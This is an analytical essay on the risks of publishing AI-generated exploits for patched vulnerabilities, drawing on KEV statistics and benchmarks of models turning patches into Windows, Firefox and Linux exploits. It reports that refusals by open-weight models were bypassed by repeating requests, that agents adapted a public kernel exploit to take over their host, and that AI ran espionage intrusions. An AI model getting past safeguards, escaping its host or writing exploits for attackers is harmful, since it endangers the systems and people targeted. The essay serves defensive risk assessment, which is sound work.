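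Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August 2026, and the deadlines in the table apply from 7 December. As of early December 2026, nobody can tell how well agencies will meet them. Cloud companies that serve the government face related patching rules from FedRAMP, the programme that certifies their services. In a June notice, FedRAMP (2026) made these rules compulsory from 7 December as well, with a grace period until 7 March 2027 for companies that follow a corrective plan. After that, it intends to revoke the certification of any service that doesn't comply.

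Organizations normally take much longer to patch than the shortest deadlines allow. In Qualys's data, about two-thirds of KEV instances were still open after a week, although not all of them would fall under the three-day rule. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It adds that agencies may struggle to determine whether an exploit can be automated or how much control it gives attackers. It also notes that the directive's guidance doesn't cover vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

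Some government systems will stay vulnerable to old, fixed bugs even if agencies meet every deadline. If a Linux kernel bug like those in Carlini and colleagues' walkthroughs isn't in the KEV catalog, the machine isn't reachable by the public and attackers can't automate the whole attack, CISA's policy lets the agency wait for the next major upgrade, which could be years away. CISA reasons that staff should spend their time on more urgent problems, which is sensible when staff are limited.

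Publishing an exploit could also shorten the deadline. If a reliable public exploit lets attackers automate an attack that previously needed an expert, the vulnerability would then count as automatable. For a vulnerability outside the KEV catalog that gives total control of a publicly reachable system, the agency's deadline would fall from 14 days to three. FedRAMP instead tells cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the companies have evidence to the contrary.

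## How often do attackers use vulnerabilities that already have a fix?

Attackers routinely use vulnerabilities that already have a fix, but they ignore the great majority of them. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck recorded the first known attacks on 495 vulnerabilities. About 70 times as many were published in the same six months. For about three-quarters of the 495, the first evidence of an attack came after the vulnerability was public.

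### How a vulnerability gets into the KEV catalog

The best-known record of what attackers use is CISA's KEV catalog. The agency started it in November 2021, after public bodies had repeatedly failed to patch well-known flaws. According to Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, a vulnerability must meet four conditions to get in:

- It has a CVE number.
- Owners can reasonably do something about it. Usually they can install a patch, but sometimes they have to change a setting or stop using the product.
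- CISA has evidence that attackers are using it or have used it, either from its own observation or from reports it trusts. A public exploit is not enough.
- It matters to the civilian part of the US federal government. CISA interprets this broadly, and includes critical infrastructure and some systems of allied governments.

CISA lists a vulnerability only if owners have a remedy, so most entries are n-days when listed, even if attackers first used them as zero-days. The listing conditions also exclude some dangerous bugs. As of January 2026, CISA had not listed the Windows flaw known as BlackLotus, because dealing with it took too much effort and expertise. Mistaken entries seem to be rare. Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026) mentions one that CISA removed in 2025 for lack of evidence.

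The KEV catalog had 1,807 entries on 30 November 2026, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage*. That is roughly half a percent of the more than 300,000 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November, 45% more than in the same part of 2025.

VulnCheck keeps a longer list, which includes vulnerabilities that have no fix or don't matter to the US government. It added 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its KEV catalog. VulnCheck also leaves real machines with vulnerable software open to attack as decoys. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers used 61 of the half-year's 495 vulnerabilities against these decoys. Only 12 of the 61 were in the KEV catalog, so a vulnerability's absence from that catalog is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it.

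### How soon attacks begin

Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest yearly study, more than by any other method. Verizon (2026) announced in May that exploitation had overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the figure was 20% a year earlier. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a similar figure of 32% for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 and could trace to a starting point. Both percentages include zero-days, so they don't show how often attackers used vulnerabilities that already had a fix.

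VulnCheck's counts come closer to an answer because they compare the date of the first evidence of attacks with the date the CVE entry appeared. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 884 vulnerabilities from 2025, and VulnCheck's half-year report covers the 495 from 2026.

| First evidence of attacks | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
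| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The median time from a vulnerability's publication to its addition to VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days to 80. VulnCheck takes this to mean that attackers are getting faster, but the table only partly supports this. The share of vulnerabilities with evidence of attacks by day 31 hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell largely because more of the remaining cases came within the first year and fewer after it. That could happen even if no attacker got faster, because the number of new CVEs rose 45% from one half-year to the next, so a larger share of all known bugs was recent.

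A CVE's publication date can also differ from the date of the fix. A manufacturer may repair a flaw without announcing it, and the CVE may appear only when somebody notices attacks. VulnCheck itself published the CVE entries for 81 of the 884 vulnerabilities, and it spent considerable time in 2025 on flaws in camera systems, whose makers often handle disclosure poorly. A flaw that was fixed without an announcement can count as "exploited before publication" even if the fix has been out for months. Garrity warns that same-day exploitation doesn't always mean a zero-day. A CVE also sometimes appears before any fix exists, which causes the opposite error. Evidence of exploitation came after publication in 77% of the 2026 cases, but that figure is only a rough estimate of how many began as attacks on fixed bugs.

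### Why the average is below zero

Mandiant's best-known figure, the mean time to exploit, seems to contradict this. It is the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first attack. The mean was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers started before the patch came out. If that were true of every bug, even quick patching would come too late to stop the first attack, and n-days might seem to pose little danger compared with zero-days.

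But a mean can be negative even when most attacks begin after the patch. Suppose attackers use ten bugs. They start on three of them 120 days before the patch, and on the other seven 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 133 days after it. The mean is

(−360 + 290) / 10 = −7 days.

Even so, the first attack came after the patch in seven cases out of ten, and the median first attack came 7.5 days after it. A few secret attacks that began long before the patch pull the mean below zero.

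The example shows only that the arithmetic is possible. Mandiant's sample may well contain more zero-days than n-days, as it did in the past. In its data on 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, attackers had used 97 before a patch existed and 41 only afterwards, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports. That sample included only vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, so a bug from 2019 that attackers first used in 2023 could not appear in it. If Mandiant chose its 2025 sample in the same way, the figure leaves out exactly the old bugs that make VulnCheck's times so long. In VulnCheck's 2025 data, 320 of the 884 vulnerabilities had been public for more than a year when evidence of attacks appeared. In an average over all 884, those 320 alone would contribute at least

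320 × 365 / 884 ≈ 132 days.

The two organisations also see different attacks. Mandiant investigates break-ins at organisations that call for help, many of them by spies or well-funded criminals. VulnCheck collects reports from more than a hundred sources, and a large share of the flaws on its list are in add-ons for WordPress, the website software.

Mandiant's figure counts only the first attack on each bug, which is its biggest limitation for judging whether these tests are safe. In early 2025, at least four groups appear to have exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP released a patch in April. Mandiant's colleagues at Google tracked six more groups that used it after the patch. For a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server, they tracked at least two groups before the July patches and three more afterwards. The average counts each flaw once, as a bug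 exploited before the fix, even though more of the known groups began using it after the fix. Both flaws were among the three that Mandiant encountered most often that year.

A zero-day remains useful after the patch comes out, as an n-day that attackers already know how to exploit. Mandiant also describes attackers who repeatedly use n-days on firewalls, routers and similar equipment, because slow patching means they don't have to find new vulnerabilities. Neither Mandiant's mean nor VulnCheck's median measures this repeated use. A count of all attacks would be more informative, but the published counts include each vulnerability only once, however many victims attackers use it against.

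### Old bugs that come back

In June 2026, CISA added CVE-2022-0492 to the KEV catalog, more than four years after a fix became available in early 2022. This Linux kernel flaw can let a program break out of its container and take over the host. It would easily have passed the "over a year" test that Carlini and colleagues applied to their Linux walkthroughs.

CISA's date shows that the agency had evidence of attacks by June 2026, but the attacks may have started earlier. For example, CISA added the Windows flaw behind the Conficker worm to its catalog in May 2026, more than 17 years after the flaw was published. Conficker was infecting computers in 2008, so most of that gap reflects how long CISA took to list the flaw. *The KEV gap*, by Kjoelen, the security chief at the firm Barracuda, instead presents the case as an example of attackers returning to an old bug. Kjoelen does warn more generally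 that a long gap can mean attacks were going on all along and CISA confirmed them late.

The catalog's early history makes this problem worse, because CISA had years of past attacks to record when it started the list. The catalog had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025. heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* (2026) reports 187 additions in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025. The remaining 867 or so entries, nearly half of today's total, were added in the catalog's first 14 months, mostly in 2022.

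Any statistic about the whole catalog includes this backlog. GCVE, whose website *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* compares several such lists, calculated in September 2026 that the median CISA entry had been public for 246 days when the agency listed it. A quarter of entries had been public for more than 1,364 days, or almost four years. GCVE cautions that the catalogs took in many older CVEs when they were founded, regardless of when the attacks happened. The 246-day median therefore mostly reflects when CISA listed the vulnerabilities, and doesn't show that attackers typically wait eight months.

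Recent additions give a better picture. Kjoelen examined the 740 vulnerabilities that CISA had added since the start of 2023. Of these, 608 dated from 2022 or later, and CISA listed them a median of nine days after publication. The other 132 were typically about five and a half years old. This division slightly understates the role of old bugs, because it counts flaws from 2022 as new even when CISA listed them much later, such as CVE-2022-0492 in 2026.

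Old bugs made up a smaller share of the catalog's additions in 2026 than in 2025. KBY Technologies found that 71% of the 2026 additions had a CVE number from that year and 13% had one from 2023 or earlier. In the same part of 2025, 22% were from 2023 or earlier. Part of that drop comes from using the same cut-off for both years, which counts two-year-old CVE numbers as old in 2025 but not in 2026. VulnCheck's list includes more old bugs. About 30% of its entries for the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year, and 11% for more than four years.

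Old bugs are therefore a substantial minority of the bugs that attackers are newly found to be using. Their share would probably be higher in a count of all attacks, because it would include attacks using bugs that entered the catalogs years ago and still work on unpatched machines.

### Whether the tests use the same kinds of bugs

Tests of AI models focus on a few kinds of software, mainly the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, the Windows and Linux kernels and, in ExploitGym, open-source programs and libraries. These targets suit researchers because they are well documented and an automatic grader can check whether an exploit worked.

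Attackers target a wider range of products. The 324 vulnerabilities that CISA added to its catalogue in 2026 came from 123 suppliers. Microsoft had 41, Cisco 22 and Google ten. The most common single products were Windows, with 14, and the Linux kernel, with nine. In VulnCheck's half-year data, one-third of the vulnerabilities were in content management systems, which people use to run websites. That share depends partly on who is looking, since Patchstack, a WordPress security firm, was the first to report 70 of the 495. In 2025 the largest category was network equipment, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, which staff use to connect to a company network from outside.

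Attackers also often use different types of bugs from those in the browser and kernel tests. The tests mostly involve memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were of other types. One let strangers upload files to a server, another let them get past a login check, and the third made a server run code hidden in data it received. Among the last 12 vulnerabilities that CISA added in 2025, which Beardsley lists, only three are plainly errors that corrupt memory. The others include missing permission checks, a built-in secret key and a faulty signature check. Twelve is a small sample, but it suggests that many real attacks don't require the long chain of primitives that ExploitBench measures.

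Even where the software is the same, the bug may serve a different purpose in an attack. Beardsley estimated that only 483 of the 1,488 vulnerabilities then in the catalog, or 32%, let an attacker break into a system over a network without a login or any action by the victim. A browser bug doesn't qualify, because someone has to open a malicious page. Most of the Linux kernel bugs in the tests don't either, because the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. The tests are therefore better evidence of what attackers can do once they can run a program on a machine or have lured a victim than of how they get through a company's firewall.

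A rough limit on the overlap is possible for Linux. *ExploitGym* has 193 kernel tasks. *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a web page that tallies CISA's data, counted 25 Linux entries in the catalog in May. Even if all nine of the year's Linux kernel additions came after that count, the total would be 34. If each task uses a different bug, at least 159 of the 193, or 82%, are not among the catalog's Linux entries. The true overlap is probably much smaller than 34, since nothing suggests that the benchmark contains every Linux bug CISA has listed. (CISA lists some kernel bugs under other names, such as Android, which could raise the limit a little.)

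For open-source libraries, the overlap is likely to be small for a different reason. Many of ExploitGym's library bugs come from CyberGym, which drew on the results of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically searches open-source code for crashes. Many bugs found this way never get a CVE number, and CISA can't add a bug to its catalog without one. Libraries still matter to attackers. Log4Shell and Heartbleed, two of the most notorious entries in the catalog, are flaws in shared components. Beardsley expects them to survive for years because owners struggle to work out which of their products contain the faulty code.

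A small overlap is only moderately reassuring. An attacker who has a foothold on a Linux server and wants full control needs a kernel exploit that works on that server, but which bug the exploit uses makes little difference. A server that hasn't received the fix for a listed bug has often also missed the fixes for unlisted bugs of the same age. An exploit from a test could therefore be as useful to the attacker as one for a bug in the catalog, even though no attacker has used that bug before.

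### The objection that most fixed bugs are never exploited

The figures give some support to the view that the typical fixed bug is harmless in practice. VulnCheck first saw attacks on 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, which equalled 1.4% of the CVEs published in that time, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Of 1,061 bugs discovered by AI systems, VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%.

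The 1.4% figure divides the number of newly attacked bugs in a period, many of them old, by the number of new CVEs in the same period, so it is not quite the chance that attackers will ever use a given bug. When the number of CVEs rises quickly, the ratio falls even if attackers are as active as ever, because attacks on the new bugs may come months or years later. The figure also includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Decoys and public reports are good at revealing mass attacks on websites, but a spy who uses a kernel exploit on a few chosen machines may never appear in the data.

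A low rate is also less reassuring when a test contains many bugs. If attackers eventually used 1.4% of the 898 vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, that would be about 13 bugs. This estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the benchmark's bugs are as attractive to attackers as the average CVE. Testers prefer bugs in widely used software, and a successful test shows which bugs can be exploited, as Carlini and colleagues' Linux exercise did. Many CVEs that attackers ignore are in obscure products or can't be turned into a useful attack, but neither is true of a Windows or Linux kernel bug with an exploit that gives full control.

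Past rates may not hold. Attackers have ignored some bugs because writing an exploit wasn't worth the time and money, and AI that writes exploits quickly and cheaply removes that reason. So far, the evidence that this has changed attackers' behaviour is mixed. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted roughly 200 vulnerabilities that attackers were using within 31 days of publication, about the same as in comparable earlier periods. Garrity (2026) concludes in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that AI's effect has been "real but modest".

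CISA added 152 vulnerabilities to the KEV catalog between the start of August and 27 November 2026, compared with 72 in the same period of 2025. Until the end of July, the two years had been fairly close, with 172 additions in 2026 and 152 in 2025. AI could have caused the rise, but so could a larger supply of new bugs or a change in how CISA works. Whatever the cause, testers can no longer rely on the calm first half of 2026 as evidence that attackers are behaving as they did before.

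## Does a published exploit give attackers anything they lack?

A published exploit saves attackers the work of writing one. This is now little help to an attacker with a strong AI model and a few thousand dollars, but it may still make an attack possible for someone who lacks the model, the money or the skill. Fewer attackers need this help each month, because models that anyone can download match the best restricted ones within about four to eight months.

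### The case that publication adds little

The usual defence of publishing exploits for fixed bugs is that the patch already reveals the bug, so attackers could have written the exploit themselves. The strength of this argument depends on how much work it takes to turn a patch into an exploit.

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tried to automate that work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Programmers often fix a bug by adding a check that rejects dangerous input, so an input that fails the new check will probably trigger the bug in the old version. The researchers' software therefore compared the two compiled versions, found the added checks and wrote a formula describing the inputs that would reach and fail each one. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then produced such an input, and they tried it on the old version.

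Their worked example shows how much an attacker can learn from a patch. A program takes a 32-bit number, adds two or three to it and reserves that much memory. If the number is close to the 32-bit maximum, the sum wraps round to almost zero and the program reserves too little memory. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the original number. Only three of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs fail that check. Someone trying numbers at random would need more than a billion attempts on average to find one, but the solver can work them out from the patch.

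The method worked on patches for five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes and at best in under 30 seconds. At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of computers to check Windows Update for a new patch. Brumley and colleagues concluded that defenders should regard anyone who has received a patch as "armed with an exploit".

Errata Security, a security firm, objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that a working exploit takes many steps and that the software automated only one of them, in certain cases. The objection is fair, because Brumley and colleagues counted as an exploit any input that made the old program break a safety rule, even if it only crashed the program. Some of their exploits may therefore have been only proofs of concept.

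The remaining steps required an expert, and experts were scarce. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis that Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. During that month, a published exploit would have given most attackers a working attack they couldn't quickly build themselves.

### What Anthropic's models made from patches

Xiao and colleagues studied how far AI has shortened that delay. In their Firefox test, each model had three tries at each patch and could use up to three million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, per try. Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and 13 of its 14 within 40 minutes. From these proofs of concept, it wrote eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours.

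Anthropic's public models were much better at crashing the JavaScript engine than at taking it over. Opus 4.5 produced proofs of concept for two of the patches and Opus 4.8 for 11, but Opus 4.8 produced only two exploits. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, and the other public models produced none.

These times somewhat overstate the models' typical speed, because the researchers counted only the fastest of the three tries for each bug. To measure reliability, they also ran each of the three best models 50 times on every patch. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept in all 50 runs for seven of the 18 bugs, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

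The Windows test was harder because the models had no source code. The 21 kernel bugs dated from January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended, so the models could not have copied someone else's exploit from that data.

The models had the compiled files, the reconstructed code, Microsoft's notices, Microsoft's public list of function names, and a function-by-function comparison of the two versions. An attacker could have had all of this on the day of the patch. The models could also test their code on a Windows machine that crashed as soon as a program misused kernel memory. To pass, an exploit had to start from a low-privilege account and gain the access of SYSTEM, the account with full control of Windows. After the automatic check, a language model reviewed each successful attempt to rule out cheating and confirm that the exploit used the assigned bug.

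Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed Windows with 13 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.8 with 15 and Mythos Preview with 18. Mythos Preview took less than six hours and about $2,200 to produce all 18 crashes. It was the only model to build full exploits. It built eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close several times. It could read and write kernel memory and had found a way around address randomisation, but it never combined these into full control.

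News reports differ on how long the eight Windows exploits took to create. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* gives 18 hours for all of them, while Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* gives 5.7 hours for the slowest. The difference may come from how the time was counted, but both times are far shorter than the week that Windows Autopatch typically needs to offer a patch to most machines.

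Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each bug. It had rated 14 of the 21 as "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "Unlikely" group. The crashes don't prove the forecasts wrong, but the full exploit is stronger evidence that forecasts based on human experts' abilities need revising.

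Xiao and colleagues write that the "binding constraint" on n-day attacks is now a few thousand dollars and API access (permission to use the model over the internet). In June, the access was much harder to get than the money. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and none of the public models built a Windows exploit, even with their safeguards off. A criminal with $2,000 couldn't have repeated the Windows results, so publishing those eight exploits then would have given most attackers something they lacked.

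### What other models can do by late 2026

Other models have since closed part of the gap. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 100 old bugs from 53 open-source projects. The models received the compiled program from before and after the fix, but no source code or description of the bug. An exploit counted only if the model used it to steal a secret file from a separate machine running the old version. The last column of the table divides the total cost, including failures, by the number of exploits.

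| Model | Bugs triggered | Working exploits | Average cost per bug tried | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 | about $140 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 | about $250 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 64 | 0 | $38 | none built |

These prices apply to weakly protected programs, because the main test left out defences that software makers commonly build into their products. When the researchers added them, GPT-5.6 could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had exploited before, although chance and technical failures may explain part of the drop. The researchers also had access to models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers don't get.

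Older models could already trigger many bugs cheaply from their patches. Pu, Li and colleagues (*Patch-to-PoC*, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patches for 100 Linux kernel bugs that people were known to have exploited. It triggered 56 of them, at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per bug. The bugs came from a Google programme that pays researchers for kernel exploits and later publishes many of them. For those bugs, publishing another exploit would add little to what attackers already have.

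Kimi K3's failure to build any exploits matches an earlier result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits, but it didn't get its own code to run on any of the 41 browser-engine bugs in ExploitBench, while the most capable models averaged 20.

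Another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, did better. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, trained it specifically on hacking tasks and announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own comparison on ExploitBench, it ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ament and colleagues also used GLM-5.3 against Firefox this autumn. They needed only one working exploit for each browser version, so their success doesn't mean that the model can exploit any given patched vulnerability.

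Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking range from four to about eight months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of twelve security benchmarks, puts it at about eight.

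The newest results are for whole intrusions into simulated networks, which require much more than writing an exploit. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three networks. Two closed models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have gone further and beaten the hardest network AISI has built, according to Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

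Open-weight models matter more to this question than you would expect from their scores, because nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use. AISI found that their safeguards were only a minor obstacle. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, at a cost of $6.12 per task compared with $15.17. An attacker can also raise a model's score by improving the software around it. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a system that runs several open-weight agents in parallel under a common plan to improve their exploit writing.

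### What a finished exploit adds to a patch

Wijayadi and colleagues also tested how much a patch helps by running GPT-5.6 on 20 of their tasks with and without the repaired program. It exploited five programs with the patch and two without it. They also read the records of all 26 successful exploits in the main test and found that in 17, the patch had led the model directly to the bug it used. Both results support the argument that a patch reveals a great deal. But even with the patch, GPT-5.6 failed on 15 of the 20 programs. If those bugs are exploitable at all, a finished exploit for any of them would give an attacker something that the patch and the model did not provide.

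A short description of the bug added much less. When the researchers supplied one on 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 went from 12 exploits to 10, a difference that could easily be chance, and Kimi K3 went from none to one. A strong model can apparently work out from the patch most of what is in the description. The descriptions covered what the bug was but not how to exploit it, so this result doesn't show that detailed walkthroughs are harmless.

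A published exploit's value to attackers also depends on which model made it, because testers such as Anthropic often use models that are better than anything attackers can get. An attacker with the same model could probably make the same exploit, so publication would save them only time and money, but one whose model is six months behind would get an exploit they can't yet make. Most of that advantage disappears once an open-weight model catches up at writing exploits, not just at hacking in general. Kimi K3 came out more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, yet it did not use any of the ExploitBench bugs to run its own code, while Mythos Preview had done so with 18.

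The cost of making an exploit matters too, because many attackers can use the same published one. Suppose an exploit costs $2,000 to make and would earn each of 100 criminals $500. None of them would make it alone, but all 100 would use a free one. If the cost falls to $140, each can profitably make their own, and publication saves each of them only $140 and the time it takes to make one. Publication may add less than this example suggests, because one criminal could make the exploit and sell it to the others, and markets for exploits do exist.

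Attackers who don't mind which bug they use can manage without publications even if their model usually fails. Opus 5 exploited only 6% of the programs in the main test. If every new patch gave it an independent 6% chance, the probability of at least one exploit from 40 patches would be

1 − 0.94^40 ≈ 92%,

at a total cost of about $600. An attacker who wants to break into one particular product can't spread the risk like this, and gains more from a published exploit for that product.

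Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers who have an exploit still have to find targets, deliver it and avoid detection. A beginner who downloads a browser or kernel exploit must first lure a victim or get into the machine. A criminal group that already sends out malicious links or controls thousands of infected computers has done that work, and a published exploit may be the only thing it lacks. The danger of publication comes mainly from organised groups like this that have no exploit writers or top models of their own.

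### What happened after exploits became public

The best-known case of a public exploit for a fixed bug is WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world on 12 May 2017 and locked people's files for ransom. It used an exploit from the US National Security Agency that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had put online on 14 April, a month after Microsoft released the patch and 28 days before the attack. Xiao and colleagues cite the 59 days between the patch and the attack as an example of how long n-day attacks used to take, but this is weak evidence of how long it takes to write an exploit from a patch, because WannaCry used a leaked one.

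The WannaCry worm contained the leaked exploit, so the evidence connecting them isn't just timing. It shows that a published exploit can cause great damage two months after a fix. We don't know what would have happened without the leak, because somebody might eventually have built a similar exploit from the patch. Today, a model might build one within hours, which would make a leak less important but a worm no less likely.

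In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) analyzed records from 11 million computers with Symantec's security software. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times, and the number of new malicious files using each bug grew by 183 to 85,000 a day.

This increase doesn't show that publishing exploits causes attacks. When a vulnerability becomes public, the description, the patch and sometimes an exploit appear at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them attackers responded to. Detection also improves once security companies know what to look for, though Bilge and Dumitras partly corrected for this by searching old download records for files that scanners later recognised. Attackers also already had working exploits for all 18 bugs.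 Bilge and Dumitras think the increase most likely came from other criminals reusing those exploits, not from criminals copying one from a security researcher.

Researchers who publish exploit code usually do so soon after disclosure. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study of 75,807 vulnerabilities by Householder and colleagues, who found public exploit code for 3,164, or about 4%. The median time to publication was two days, and the mean was 91 days because a few exploits came out much later. Most evidence on the effects of publication is therefore about exploits that appeared within days of disclosure, and is less informative about a walkthrough that a tester publishes a year after the fix.

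Public exploit code is also a poor guide to what attackers use. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared Exploit-DB, a public collection of exploits, with Symantec's records of real attacks and found that the collection did not reliably identify the bugs under attack. Exploits that criminals trade among themselves are a better guide. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied an underground market and found that attackers were more likely to use an exploit if traders had discussed it more. But traders probably discuss exploits more when they work well, so the discussion may not have caused the attacks.

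The same difficulty affects any comparison between bugs with and without a public exploit. Popular software attracts both criminals and the researchers who publish exploits, so attacks and published exploits would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. Researchers also sometimes publish an exploit because attacks have already begun. To isolate the effect of publication, someone would have to publish exploits for a random half of a set of similar bugs and compare the number of attacks on each half, which would mean deliberately putting people at risk.

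*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes somewhat closer to separating cause from correlation by comparing companies in Project Glasswing with others that had no access. Through this programme, Anthropic gave a small group of large US companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. The number of participants' vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to 26 large non-Chinese companies, roughly in line with participants' disclosures. The number that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

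One explanation is that attackers can handle only so many bugs at a time and pick the most profitable, so more exploits give them more choice without leading to more attacks. Mosk can rule out a doubling in the number of exploited bugs, but not a moderate rise. The study also counts each bug once, so it would miss a public exploit that turned ten attacks on a bug into ten thousand. And because disclosures rose along with exploits, it doesn't show the effect of exploit code alone.

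Mosk also cites older research which found that attacks become more frequent after a patch or a disclosure. This fits the argument that patches help attackers even when nobody publishes an exploit.

Averages can also hide the rare case that does most of the damage. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) describes an analysis of 20 zero-day vulnerabilities in which two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for a few dozen each. If published exploits follow the same pattern, a study could find almost no effect for the typical bug and still miss one that leads to an attack on the scale of WannaCry. The same article reports that attackers often use an exploit for two or three years before replacing it on a large scale, so groups that already have one that works may have little interest in an exploit for an old bug.

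### AI in real attacks

Published exploits would matter less if attackers were already using AI to build their own n-day exploits. This is hard for outsiders to establish, because they can seldom tell from an exploit used in an attack whether a person or a model wrote it, or whether the attacker copied it.

There is better evidence that attackers use AI to run intrusions. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, mentions a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also mentions attacks on several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026, which it links to suspected Chinese actors. These are probably the attacks on Taiwan's government that Axios describes. The security firm Dream found that the attackers in that case had used open-source AI agents.

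Running an intrusion is a different task from turning a patch into an exploit. An intruder can carry out much of an intrusion with stolen passwords and exploits that other people wrote, and an AI agent with web access can find a published exploit as easily as a person can. AI may also make published exploits more useful, because an agent can adapt one to a slightly different system, which used to take an expert. In July, OpenAI's agents adapted a public kernel exploit and used it to take over their host.

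## Which exploitation techniques carry over to other bugs?

The later stages of an exploit often carry over to other bugs in the same software. Fixing a bug blocks the stage that triggers it, but the methods for turning a bug into control of a program and for getting past general defences depend mostly on the software, so an attacker can reuse them with a different bug. Most of the methods that models are known to have used in tests on already-fixed bugs were public beforehand, so repeating them adds little to what attackers can already learn. When a test produces a new method, the age of the fix is a poor guide to whether publishing the method is safe, because it may still work with other bugs.

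### Parts of an exploit that outlast the bug

Suppose a bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, lets a web page read slightly past the end of a list. The first part of the exploit sets up that faulty read, the second turns it into primitives, and later parts escape V8's sandbox and run the attacker's code. When Google fixes the bug, the first part becomes useless against updated browsers, but an attacker who finds another bug that leads to the same primitives may be able to reuse the rest with small changes.

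Memory addresses and the distances between pieces of data differ from one build to the next, so an exploit that hard-codes them can fail on another build that still has the bug.

ExploitBench is useful here because Lee and Brumley grade these parts separately. For each of their 41 fixed V8 bugs, programs check up to 16 capabilities, with no human or AI judge:

- Tier 5 has two capabilities, which are running the function that the patch changed and running the exact lines. A special build of V8 records which code ran.
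- Tier 4 has three, all of which require an input that makes the vulnerable build misbehave, for example by crashing, when the fixed build doesn't.
- Tier 3 has four, which together let an attacker locate, fake, read and change data inside V8's sandbox. The grader creates a new object or random number each time and checks whether the exploit can find or alter it.
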